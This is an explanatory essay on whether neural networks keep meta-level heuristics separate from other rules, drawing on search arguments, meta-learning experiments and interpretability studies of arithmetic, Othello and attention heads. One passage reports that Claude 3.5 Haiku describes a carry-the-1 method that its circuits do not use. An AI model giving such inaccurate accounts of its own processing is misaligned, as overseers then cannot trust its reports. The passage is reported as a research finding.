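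Thane Ruthenis argued in a comment on the post that generality is also directly useful, because a system that keeps facing unfamiliar situations can't rely on memorised responses, however many it can store. Wentworth agreed that he had missed this.

Wentworth uses "search" to mean working out a plan in parts, rather than listing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. For example, someone planning a shopping trip notices that her time is scarce and shops are plentiful, so she first finds a gap in her calendar and then picks a shop near wherever she will be. A search can also split a problem into smaller problems of the same kind. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can include finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which the same procedure can handle with a different destination. Wentworth sees this as another reason to expect one search that accepts many goals.

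But search is slow without heuristics, and heuristics tend to be specialised. Straight-line distance helps with finding a route but not with moderating an online debate. Wentworth's main answer is problem relaxation, which means ignoring some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem, and using its solution to guide the search for a solution to the original.

His example is a maze. A walker at a junction knows where the exit is but can't see over the hedges, so she ignores the walls and estimates the distance from the end of each path in a straight line. From the corner at the end of the left-hand path, the exit is 24 metres east and 32 metres north, or 40 metres in a straight line. From the corner at the end of the right-hand path, it is 36 metres east and 48 metres north, or 60 metres. She tries the left-hand path first because its estimate is shorter. It may be a dead end,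 in which case she comes back and goes right, but the estimate took almost no effort and gave her somewhere to start.

The same procedure works for the shopping trip. If the shopper ignores everything except time, she gets the rule "find a free slot first". By Lang's test, relaxation is a meta-heuristic, while the rules about distance and calendars are object-level. The search itself is harder to classify, because it returns a plan rather than a heuristic but also decides which part of the problem to work on next.

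Lang doubted that "relax the problem" was a clear instruction. In his comment, he suggested that a system would already need some idea of how problems naturally divide up, and would need to know which constraints to drop. The shopper starts with her calendar because she knows she is busy, which is a fact about her life rather than about planning. So a system can't use even this very general meta-level heuristic without object-level knowledge.

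### Heuristics that depend on the environment

Wentworth also answers the problem of specialised heuristics by arguing that heuristics usually depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Finding a free slot first is a good way for a busy person to plan a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema, but it is less useful for all three when someone has plenty of free time. Straight-line distance is a useful heuristic for road trips between most pairs of places. Relaxing constraints produces heuristics, and an environment has constraints, such as the laws of physics or a person's budget, that stay the same when the goal changes.

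If Wentworth is right, it makes sense for a network to store its heuristics separately from its current goal, since the same heuristics will be useful for the next goal too. But this separates heuristics from goals, and the network could still store heuristics about the world and heuristics about reasoning together. Having heuristics that work for many goals might even make meta-level heuristics less necessary. Wentworth concludes that an efficient search will probably either generate heuristics in some general way or use ones that suit its environment whatever the goal. A network trained in only one environment could learn a set of heuristics that work there and never learn to generate new ones.

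Compactness doesn't clearly favour separation either. A network with a strong tendency to save weights might use the same ones to look for a factor of 24 and to look for an easier method, much as EURISKO had no separate machinery for rules about rules. Wentworth's argument gives a better reason to expect networks to have meta-level heuristics than to expect them to keep those heuristics separate.

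### The cost of searching

Ivan Vendrov argues in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that training might not favour search at all. He suspects that people expect gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps, to produce search because human programmers often write programs that search. A programmer's time usually costs more than a computer's, so programmers prefer short programs, and short programs often use search. But a program's length doesn't determine how long it takes to run. His extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items.

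A network can't do that, because it can only do a fixed amount of calculation. Vendrov imagines one with 50 steps, each of up to 100 million multiplications and additions, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Whatever calculation and memory the network uses for searching is unavailable for rules that give good answers directly. He thinks training may well produce a diffuse bundle of heuristics instead, much like what other researchers call a bag of heuristics.

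*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* already allowed for some of this. It predicted that any penalty on running time would favour heuristics worked out in advance, during training. It also raised the problem that gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, while a search procedure may not help at all until much of it is in place.

Trial and error in evolution produced humans, who can search, but Vendrov argues that this is a poor precedent for gradient descent. Evolution had to specify the brain through a genome, which strongly favours compact designs. Gradient descent sets every weight directly and has no such bottleneck. He makes an exception for tasks like random mazes, which have few regularities for a shortcut to exploit. In those tasks, search is efficient compared with the alternatives, and a mild preference for simplicity could be enough to produce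 it.

Vendrov and Wentworth disagree partly about what "search" means. Vendrov counts a process as search to the extent that it evaluates many candidates, so a person who solves a problem by considering a few dozen possibilities, with a lot of help from analogies, isn't doing much of it. Wentworth calls that advanced search because he cares about the range of problems the person can take on. Even if an experiment found no search in Vendrov's sense, the network might still have meta-level heuristics, because it could choose between methods very well without comparing many of them.

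In a comment on Wentworth's post, Vendrov called the existence of general ways of making heuristics a strong argument. He now thought it substantially more likely that networks would learn something like A*, a route-finding method that uses estimates such as straight-line distance to decide which partial routes to extend. He found the argument about splitting problems into smaller ones less convincing, because he thought it applied only to recurrent networks. These reuse the same weights at every step, passing activations from one step to the next. Language models are mostly transformers, where each layer has its own weights, so a search that had to run five times before the next word might need five copies of itself in the network. A thinking model partly avoids this problem because it reuses all its weights for each word of its written reasoning.

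He still rejected the compactness premise. He argued that gradient descent, combined with the common practice of steadily shrinking the weights, generalises because it finds solutions with a low L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A solution with a low norm doesn't necessarily have a short description. Suppose ten connections carry the same signal and the network needs to multiply it by 10. It could use one connection with a weight of 10, which gives a norm of 10, or all ten with a weight of 1 each, which gives a norm of about 3.2. The second solution has the lower norm, although it uses ten times as many connections.

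This is a serious objection to expecting a neat search module, because a bias towards spreading a job over many connections gives no reason to expect one. It is a weaker objection to expecting general rules. Vendrov points to a network in which shrinking the weights slowly replaced memorised answers with a general algorithm. He and Wentworth agree that training can favour generality, but they disagree about whether the general solution will also be small.

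Vendrov also argued that if big networks had so many spare weights, people should be able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but that in practice they had managed only about 2 before performance fell dramatically. He gave no source for this rough figure, which dates from 2022. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a network's weights can be free to vary even if none of them can be deleted. For example, if all that matters is that two weights multiply to 6, they could be 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, but neither can be 0.

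Bushnaq had also done some mathematics suggesting that the two kinds of simplicity might be related after all. The fewer independent features a network has, and the smaller they are, the more its weights can vary without hurting its performance. He thought a low norm might act as a penalty on passing information between parts of the network, and mentioned biology papers in which penalizing connections led to modules. He wasn't sure he had seen anyone test this with the L2 norm. Vendrov said his view would depend on whether the two kinds of simplicity were roughly equivalent.

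### Heuristics that steer a search

A network might have both a general search and many specialised heuristics. Ruthenis's *Value Formation*, an essay mainly about how an AI system might get its values, describes how this could happen. It is a thought experiment, and Ruthenis assumes that training eventually adds a general search because fixed heuristics can't cope with a complex environment. The essay is therefore a detailed account of what might happen if a search appeared, but it isn't evidence that one will.

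At first, the network has only heuristics, each of which recommends an action in response to some part of the world. One might detect cats and another mice, with no shared knowledge of animals. A cat in the room changes the odds of finding a mouse there, so the network predicts better once it pools this information in a single model of the world.

The heuristics also need some coordination, because two of them can recommend incompatible actions. Ruthenis proposes a shared channel in which each heuristic registers how strongly it applies. Their scales can differ, so a heuristic that ranges from 30 to 500 would override one that ranges from 0 to 10 whenever they conflict. The channel also lets one heuristic respond to another's signal without repeating the calculation behind it.

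Nothing else pushes the heuristics towards a common format. When the general search appears, it can easily connect to the world model and the shared channel, but it has no access to how each heuristic works. Training won't simply put the search in charge, because the network would lose everything its heuristics had captured, and training makes only changes that help straight away. Instead, the heuristics come to steer the search at three points:

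- They affect its input by setting the problem, as when pain makes someone think only about how to stop it.
- They affect its process, as when someone afraid of a thing avoids even considering plans that involve it.
- They affect its output by overriding it, as when someone steps back from sudden danger regardless of what she had planned.

All three could happen in arithmetic. Recognising that 24 is 6 × 4 might change 17 × 24 to 17 × 6 × 4 before the search begins, or make the search more likely to use factors. A rule about last digits might then override the answer.

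The search also affects the heuristics. It can record when they become active and which ones go together, or simulate a situation to test how they respond. The results go into the world model, where they can help with long-term plans. Some heuristics also interfere with this process, for example by blocking any change to a cherished belief, and Ruthenis calls these meta-heuristics. They control reasoning without necessarily producing new heuristics, so he uses the word more broadly than Lang does. He also thinks the search would need a separate feedback loop to track its own activity, which is a reason to expect monitoring to develop separately from problem-solving ability.

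The two levels are distinct in this model because each heuristic covers its own subject, while the search works on any subject. But they constantly affect each other, so an experimenter might find them in different weights and still be unable to change a heuristic without changing what the search does.

### Learning after the weights stop changing

An experiment on much simpler networks shows how one kind of learning can arise inside another. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and their colleagues at DeepMind wanted to explain how the brain learns from rewards. They trained recurrent networks with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to make rewarded actions more likely.

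In each game of the basic task, the network chose between left and right 100 times. Each side gave a reward with its own probability, which the network wasn't given and which changed from game to game. After many games, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on new games. It still tried both sides and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms. Its weights couldn't change, so it must have been learning through its activations.

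The network also learned quite differently from the way it was trained. In a version where the payouts were sometimes stable and sometimes changeable, it adjusted to new results faster in the changeable periods. Its learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to train it, and about 37% of its units tracked how changeable the payouts were. In another version, the network had to find out which of two unfamiliar images gave a reward. After training, it needed just one try with each new pair, though only 14 of the 50 networks reached the best performance.

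DeepMind (2018) said in its public account of the research that the network had learned "general principles about how to learn efficiently". These would be meta-level heuristics, and they can naturally be separated from the rest, because the weights contain the method of learning while the activations contain what the network has found out in the current game.

But the weights also contain facts about the environment. In one version of the game, the two probabilities always added up to 1, so a bad result on the left was evidence for the right. Networks trained on this version found the better side faster. "If left is bad, right is good" is both a fact about the game and a rule about how to learn, and the network may well have used a single representation for both. It was a single set of units, all connected to one another, with no separate part for learning. Signals for the upcoming action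 were present throughout the network.

*Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a forum post about an interview with one of the researchers, set off a long argument over how much this proves. It reported that a learning algorithm will appear inside a system with memory if reinforcement learning trains the system on a series of similar tasks. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, replied that this was basic theory. He argued that the only way to find out which side gives more reward is to try them, so any good strategy has to depend on past rewards, and reinforcement learning can be expected to find one. He didn't mind calling the result a learning algorithm, but he thought the finding should hardly change anyone's mind.

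Another commenter suggested that the network might be using a simple heuristic, such as choosing whatever had done best over the last ten steps 90% of the time and choosing at random otherwise. Someone else answered that this would do worse than the best possible strategy and would need only one unit to track the current winner. The activity across the networks looked more like a fast approximation to Bayesian inference, in which the network keeps a running summary of the evidence about which game it is in.

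Results from another of Wang and Kurth-Nelson's tasks also count against the network using only the simplest heuristics. Choosing left led to place A 80% of the time and to place B otherwise, while choosing right did the opposite. Suppose the network went left, ended up at B by chance and got a reward. A learner that just repeats successful actions would go left again, but one that knows the layout would go right, because that usually leads to B. The trained network behaved like the second learner, even though it was trained with a method of the first kind.

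The network can't have memorised a response to every possible game, because each choice has four possible outcomes (left or right, paid or not), so 100 choices can go in 4^100 ways, or about 10^60. It must be summarising what has happened so far. But a summary can be little more than a running tally, and updating one doesn't require a separate part of the network. Shah's scepticism about separation seems justified, because the network would behave the same way whether or not its method of learning was in a separate part.

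### What each view predicts

If Wentworth is right, some parts of a network should do the same job for very different problems. The parts that help it find a way through a maze would also help it plan a shopping trip. Removing them would make the network worse at both tasks but leave its information about mazes and shops intact. It should also be possible to give the network's search a new goal without disturbing the heuristics it uses. Networks that learn to plan in games are an obvious place to look for this separation.

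A network with a general way of making heuristics should cope when the old ones stop working, and Nathan Helm-Burger proposes a test for this in a comment. Suppose a new maze has a pair of magic doors, and walking into one brings you out of the other. The exit is 50 metres away, but one door is only 5 metres away and the other is 10 metres from the exit. Ignoring the walls now gives an estimated distance to the exit of 15 metres. A network that had only memorised the straight-line rule would head for the exit, while one that could relax the new problem would head for the nearby door.

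Vendrov's original view predicts that most parts will be specific to a subject. Removing one might ruin the network's chess without affecting its route planning. No single part would be essential to planning in general, except perhaps in networks trained on tasks like random mazes. If a low norm also spreads each job over many weak connections, removing any small part should make little difference.

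On Ruthenis's account, a network would have only heuristics early in training and develop search later. Removing the search after that should leave the network performing about as well as its heuristics do alone, which he assumes is well above chance. Removing a heuristic could change which problem the search is applied to, so the interaction term for the two removals should be nonzero.

The recurrent networks allow a more direct test. They store what they have learned about a game in their activations, so copying the activations from a game where the left side gives more reward into a new game should make the network favour the left. If the network's method of learning is separate, some ablations should stop it learning from further rewards but still let it act on the copied activations. If the method is mixed in with everything else, ablations that stop it learning should usually impair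 its choices too.

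## Are the rules that networks learn tied to particular content?

The bag-of-heuristics hypothesis is a more ambitious version of Vendrov's idea that training produces a diffuse bundle of heuristics. It says that everything a neural network computes comes from many small, simple rules learned from its training data. One rule might be a lookup, such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and another might be a piece of logic, such as "if there are dog ears and a dog's snout, this is probably a dog". Each layer has many rules, and later layers use their results. The network handles new problems by recombining these rules, and any searching or planning it does uses the same kind of rules.

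A network like this could still have meta-level heuristics, such as "check the answer after a long calculation", but there would be no particular reason for these to be separate from its other rules.

The researcher who proposed the hypothesis in 2024 admitted that parts of it may be impossible to falsify, because enough simple rules can describe any computation. The proposer answered that a narrower claim could turn out to be false, namely that people will be able to understand the rules and how they combine. A critic replied that this claim doesn't follow from the hypothesis, since a computer can be hard to understand even if anyone can understand a single logic gate in it. The critic wanted definite limits, such as each rule depending on fewer than five rules below it. The proposer preferred to collect more evidence first.

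Without such limits, the hypothesis says little about separation, because it fits Davis's layered program as well as Lenat's uniform one.

The hypothesis is also hard to test from a model's answers. GPT-4 can decode a cipher that moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so that a shift of one turns "stay" into "tubz". It does unusually well with a shift of 13, by far the most common version, which suggests memorised rules. But it also does better with small shifts than with large ones. Some people take this as a sign of a general procedure that moves one place at a time and occasionally makes a mistake. The hypothesis's proposer suggested that the model might instead have separate rules ("b becomes a", "c becomes b") and be able to chain only a limited number of them. Both accounts fit the scores, so telling them apart would require an experiment on the network's internals.

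### Arithmetic with thousands of small rules

Arithmetic is a good place to look because a network could have learned a general algorithm for it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, including versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They used short arithmetic problems, such as "226 − 68 =", that the models got right. To find the parts of each model that mattered, they patched in activations from a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far this moved the model towards the other problem's answer.

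In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads (parts of a layer that carry information from one place in the text to another) brought the two numbers and the minus sign together at the equals sign. The later layers then produced the answer there. Nikankin and colleagues tested this circuit by holding everything outside it at its average activation. The right answer's score was still 96% of its score in the whole model, after adjusting for what the averages alone would give.

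About 200 neurons (the individual units of the network) in each of the later layers, or 1.5%, were enough to do most of the computation there. One of them was highly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to only one of the two numbers, for example when it was even, and often passed this information to later layers instead of favouring particular answers.

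As a simplified illustration, three rules are enough to solve 226 − 68:

- The result is between 150 and 180.
- The result ends in 8.
- The result leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178. Dividing these by 3 gives remainders of 2, 0 and 1, so only 158 gets support from all three rules. None of the rules is a method for subtracting, and they can run in any order or all at once.

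Nikankin and colleagues listed types of rules and compared the arithmetic problems that most activated each neuron with the problems that each rule covers. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap was above 60%. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule.

The researchers then tested whether the model used these rules to get its answers. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the sums it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and usually lowered accuracy less on other sums. Accuracy fell no further because other rules still favoured the right answer. Removing neurons for several rules that applied to the same sum lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply.

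The model's mistakes also fit this account. On average, more neurons applied to the sums it got wrong than to the sums it got right, but those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's score. The errors therefore seem to come more from too little combined support for the right answer than from a missed step, such as carrying a digit.

Pythia 6.9B, whose developers published copies from different stages of its training, showed no sign of learning these rules early and later replacing them with something better. The final rules built up gradually, and at every stage from 23,000 to 143,000 training steps, removing 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

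One reason for caution is that people chose the rule types, and simple rules are easier to find than complicated ones. Another is that the models process numbers such as 226 as single units, which makes it harder to use a digit-by-digit school method. The models also had to answer immediately, with no written working.

Every rule in these experiments was object-level, but the design made other kinds unlikely to appear. Nikankin and colleagues left worked examples out of the prompts so that the circuit would contain only arithmetic. A model that has to answer "226 − 68 =" immediately has little opportunity to choose a method or check the result.

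### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from the company Anthropic. They used attribution graphs to trace how it added 36 and 59. Two paths ran side by side:

1. One path worked out the rough size. Features for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" led to a feature for a sum near 92.
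2. The other path worked out the last digit. Features for one number ending in 6 and the other in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The model answered 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The researchers describe the features in the middle of each path as lookup tables because they map a property of the two numbers being added directly to a property of the sum.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same two paths and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues' explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its circuits for adding came from whatever adjustments made its answers more accurate. "Carry the 1" may therefore be something the model has learned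 about how people describe addition rather than a rule it follows, and a model's account of its method is poor evidence of the method it used.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that did not look like arithmetic exercises. One, a list of academic references, included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number, which for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to add 38 or 39 minutes to a time that ended in 6.

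This rule works only for numbers ending in 6 and 9, but it works in a bibliography as well as in a sum, so a rule can be narrow in one way and general in another. Something else in the model has to recognise that a journal reference calls for addition and find the numbers to add. That step is probably the part of the process most like choosing a method, but Lindsey and colleagues leave open how it happens.

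The researchers' methods gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes, so Claude 3.5 Haiku may well add in other ways at other times.

### A board built from local rules

A network whose rules are narrow can still have a coherent picture of something. One example is a network trained on the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then become the player's.

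Othello-GPT is a small transformer with 25 million weights, trained only on lists of random legal moves, such as "C3, C4, D5", to predict which moves could come next. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. Even so, researchers could train simple probes to read the state of each square from its activations with near-perfect accuracy, once they labeled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty. These labels worked because the network represents the board from the point of view of whoever is about to move. Changing this internal board also changed which moves the network predicted, so the network was using the board to make its predictions.

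The network seems to compute this coherent board piecemeal. Nikankin and colleagues mention it as another case of a network that relies on many heuristics. One neuron, roughly speaking, marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent if someone has just played on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron doesn't respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. The rule is sometimes wrong, for instance when B4 already belonged to the player, and later layers then have to correct it.

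Other neurons detect arrangements that make a particular move legal. The game has 1,036 of these arrangements, and neurons in three of the network's eight layers detected 75% of them almost perfectly. Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because some moves, such as playing in a corner, are rarely legal early in the game. The researchers who found these rules thought the network was probably only a collection of independent heuristics, but they couldn't rule out that it also had a single compact algorithm.

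The bag of heuristics may reflect the limits of this kind of network as much as a preference in training. A person following a game updates the board after each move and works out the next position from it. A transformer finishes computing the board only in its later layers, and its early layers can't use the finished board from the previous move. The network therefore has to work out the whole position again from the list of moves, in only eight layers. One commentator doubted that a network of this shape could use a more systematic method. The commentator also doubted that a general rule would be simpler, since the network would still have to apply it separately all over the board.

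*How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), a later study of a transformer trained on Othello, used sparse autoencoders and reports a more orderly structure. Early layers detect patterns on the board, deeper layers track how moves change it, and some features represent strategic properties such as whether a disc is stable. These features are more abstract than a rule about the square A4, though they could still be made up of many local rules.

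In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that language models contain a hierarchy of mechanisms, from memorised fragments and shallow heuristics to compact circuits that capture a general principle, and that the higher mechanisms don't replace the lower ones. On this view, it makes more sense to ask which mechanism handles a particular task than whether a model is a bag of heuristics.

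### Operations that work on any content

The best evidence of general rules comes from attention heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes pairs of heads, in different layers, that continue repeated patterns. Suppose a story mentions Zorvik Plint, a name that never appeared in the training data. When "Zorvik" comes up again, the model can predict "Plint". The head in the earlier layer has already labeled "Plint" as the word that came right after "Zorvik". The head in the later layer, called an induction head, finds the word with that label and copies it.

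Induction heads work regardless of what the words mean. To identify these heads, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, gave models 50 random words or word fragments followed by the same 50 again. During the repeat, they measured how strongly each head attended to the item that had followed the current one the first time. A head with a high score is applying a rule that isn't tied to particular content, because a random sequence has no subject matter to rely on.

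Other heads represent which task a prompt calls for. If a prompt contains "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a language model will usually continue with "Lima", although the prompt doesn't say that the task is to name capitals. *Function vectors* are directions that represent the task. Researchers make one by averaging the outputs of certain heads over many prompts for the same task and adding the averages together. If they then add the vector to the model's activations on a prompt with no useful examples, the model will often do the task anyway. The vector for capitals works for Peru or Kenya because it specifies only the task, and the prompt supplies the country.

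To find the heads responsible, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, so that France might be paired with Tokyo. They then replaced one head's output with its average from unshuffled prompts and measured how much more likely this made the right answer. They scored every head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and compared the top 2% of heads for function vectors with the top 2% for induction.

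The induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlapped. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. They were still related, since the function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90% to 95% of all heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had already reported something similar in GPT-J. Many of the important heads attended to the answers in the examples, as induction heads might, but several didn't behave like induction heads on random sequences.

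Yin and Steinhardt then ablated heads and tested how well the models could learn 19 tasks from ten examples each. Removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Most of the apparent damage from removing induction heads came from heads that were also function-vector heads. When the researchers left the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights did about as little damage as removing heads at random.

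A different measure gave the opposite result. It was how much better a model predicts the 500th word or word fragment of an ordinary text than the 50th, which shows how much the model benefits from the extra context. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. This comes close to a double dissociation, but both kinds of heads perform general operations, and neither operation is clearly about how to reason.

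In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction, the simpler operation, helps a network learn the more complex one, though they also consider that these heads may perform several tasks at once.

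The function vectors in these experiments specify which task to do, such as giving a capital, a plural or a past tense. They affect what the model does next, but they aren't meta-level heuristics because they don't specify how to do the task. A vector for choosing a method would have to distinguish between two ways of doing the same task, such as working out 17 × 24 by long multiplication or as 17 × 6 × 4. Function vectors like these are closer to the goals in Wentworth's account of search, which a network can change while it keeps its heuristics.

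Function vectors still show that a language model can represent a task separately from its input, and that researchers can move the task representation into a new prompt without the original input. If a model also represented its choice of method this way, the same technique could find it.

### Choosing a method without a part that chooses

A network doesn't need such a representation to use the right method, because narrow rules can settle the matter among themselves. Suppose that a network has two rules for sums that mix addition and multiplication. One rule adds first and the other multiplies first, so for 4 + 5 × 3 they favour 27 and 19. The strengths here are invented:

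| Rule and condition | 4 + 5 × 3 | (4 + 5) × 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Add first: 2 points for 27, plus 3 if there are brackets around the addition | 2 | 5 |
| Multiply first: 4 points for 19 | 4 | 4 |
| Answer with more points | 19 | 27 |

The network uses the right method both times. Which method it uses depends on the conditions in each rule and on the final total, and no part of the network compares the methods. Something similar may happen with the four operations of arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. A subtraction neuron can be one that activates only when there is a minus sign, in which case no separate part of the network has to detect the sign and route the problem to a subtraction circuit.

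Davis's original reason for having meta-rules was that his program had too many rules to try. That reason doesn't apply within a layer of a neural network, which applies all its neurons at once and so doesn't need to order them first. It applies again when a model writes out its reasoning, because the model can write only one line at a time.

Adding up rules has a drawback that Davis would have recognised. Each rule in the table has only one strength, which has to reflect both whether the rule is true and whether it is worth trying. If training lowers the strength of "add first" because it is usually the wrong method, the rule will also have less influence when it is right, unless another condition, such as the one about brackets, makes up for it.

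Claude 3.5 Haiku may have something more like a selector. Lindsey and colleagues traced how it completed "(4 + 5) * 3" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering 9, but they also supplied the 9 to a later multiplication. Other features responded to the type of expression and strengthened the circuits that used 9 as an intermediate step. By Lang's test, these features are arguably meta-level, since they respond to a problem by promoting one way of solving it. They are also specific to arithmetic, as METARULE001 was to the stock market. But the bonus for brackets in the table has much the same effect, though it is only a condition in an ordinary rule. We could call it a rule about numbers because of what triggers it, or a rule about methods because of what it does.

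Some people extend this picture to everything a language model does. They see a model as something like an enormous lookup table of shallow circuits, each able to do only a limited number of steps in a row. The circuits share the same neurons and can use one another's outputs. A quick process with few steps uses superficial features of the problem to choose the circuits. This would explain why, as the view's main proponent observed, models often seem to try one strategy after another instead of using the details of a failure to work out a better one.

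The idea is speculative, and a network made of shallow parts can still behave in complex ways. Critics point out that enough simple circuits can be combined into any program, and that a model can chain them over long written reasoning. The model can also pass far more information to later steps than the words it writes, because those steps have access to many of the activations from earlier ones.

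If selection is spread across the conditions of many rules, some tests for separation will give misleading results. A probe could probably still detect which method a model is about to use, since different rules would be active for each. A steering vector might even change the method by making many conditions appear to hold. Neither result would mean that the model stores its choice of method in a separate place. Ablation would be more revealing. If there were a separate selector, it should be possible to remove it and leave a model that can still carry out each method when told which to use, but chooses badly between them. Any ablation that badly damages the choice should also damage the methods if selection is instead spread across the rules.

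## Are facts and reasoning stored in different weights?

Researchers looking for separate storage have mostly compared facts with reasoning, and they usually test reasoning with logic puzzles or maths problems. Solving these is object-level by Lang's definition. A clean split between facts and reasoning therefore wouldn't settle whether meta-level heuristics have their own weights, but it would show that a network can use different weights for different functions.

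### Sharp and flat directions

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) divided a model's weights according to loss curvature. The loss is a number that measures how badly a model predicts text, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to many weights. It has high curvature if changing a trained model's weights slightly in that direction makes the loss rise steeply, and it is flat if the loss hardly rises.

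Near a minimum of the loss, moving the weights a distance t in a direction with curvature c adds about ½ct² to the loss. A step of 0.1 adds 0.25 if the curvature is 50, but only 0.01 if the curvature is 2.

Earlier research had linked memorised texts to high curvature. A model can recite a passage word for word only if some combinations of weights are just right, so a small change can spoil the recitation. Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over a large amount of text, which linked memorisation to low curvature instead, because each memorised text is sensitive to changes in different combinations of weights.

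Suppose that, out of 1,000 texts, one direction has a curvature of 50 for a single memorised text and 0 for the rest, so its average curvature is 50 / 1,000 = 0.05. Suppose another direction helps with grammar and has a curvature of 2 for every text, so its average is 2. The first direction is 25 times sharper than the second for the memorised text, but 40 times flatter on average. A direction that looks flat on average is therefore either useless or useful for only a few inputs.

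### Ranking the components

Measuring curvature exactly is impractical because it depends on every pair of weights. A block of weights with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and so a trillion pairs. Merullo and colleagues used a standard approximation called K-FAC:

F ≈ G ⊗ A

F is the full table of curvature. A records how the inputs vary together, averaged over the data. G does the same for the gradients at the outputs, which measure how fast the loss changes with each output. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of G by every entry of A. In this example, G and A have only a million entries each. The approximation treats the inputs and the gradients as unrelated, which is only roughly true.

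A standard calculation then splits each table into independent directions (its eigenvectors), each with a strength (its eigenvalue), written λᵢ for G and μⱼ for A. Pairing output direction i with input direction j gives one component of the weights, whose average curvature is λᵢμⱼ. Merullo and colleagues ranked the components by this product, kept the highest-ranked ones until they made up a chosen share of the total curvature, and removed the rest.

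Take a tiny block with two inputs, a₁ and a₂, and two outputs:

- first output = 4a₁ + 2a₂
- second output = 5a₁ + a₂

Suppose A has 5s on its diagonal and 3s elsewhere. The 3s mean that the two inputs tend to rise and fall together. The input directions are the sum of the inputs, with strength 5 + 3 = 8, and their difference, with strength 5 − 3 = 2. Suppose G has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Its directions are the two outputs, with strengths 3 and 1.

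The next step is to rewrite each output in terms of the sum and the difference:

- first output = 3(a₁ + a₂) + 1(a₁ − a₂)
- second output = 3(a₁ + a₂) + 2(a₁ − a₂)

This gives four components:

| Component | λ | μ | λμ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output, sum of inputs | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| Second output, sum of inputs | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| First output, difference of inputs | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Second output, difference of inputs | 1 | 2 | 2 |

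The components total 40. Keeping 90% requires at least 36, and the top three add up to 38, so only the last one is removed. The second output becomes 3(a₁ + a₂), so its weights change from 5 and 1 to 3 and 3.

The edit removed a pattern that ran across two weights without deleting either one. Separate storage here means separate directions in the weights, much as a feature is a direction in the activations. The same weight can contribute to both a fact and a piece of reasoning.

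### What the edit damaged

Memorisation is easiest to recognise in an image classifier, so Merullo and colleagues trained one on photographs, 10% of which had random labels. A network can learn a random label only by memorising it. After they removed the low-curvature components, the network gave the random label to 3.5% of these mislabelled photographs, down from 81.6%, and the correct label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Evidently, the network had learned to recognise much of what was in the pictures, but the memorised labels had been overriding this.

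The main experiment used OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training text is public, so Merullo and colleagues could find passages that the model had memorised. They estimated A and G from about 20 million words and word fragments, then edited layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32, keeping 60% of the curvature. They changed only the part of each layer that contains its neurons and left the attention heads unchanged.

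| Task | Before (%) | After (%) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training text | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40% |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
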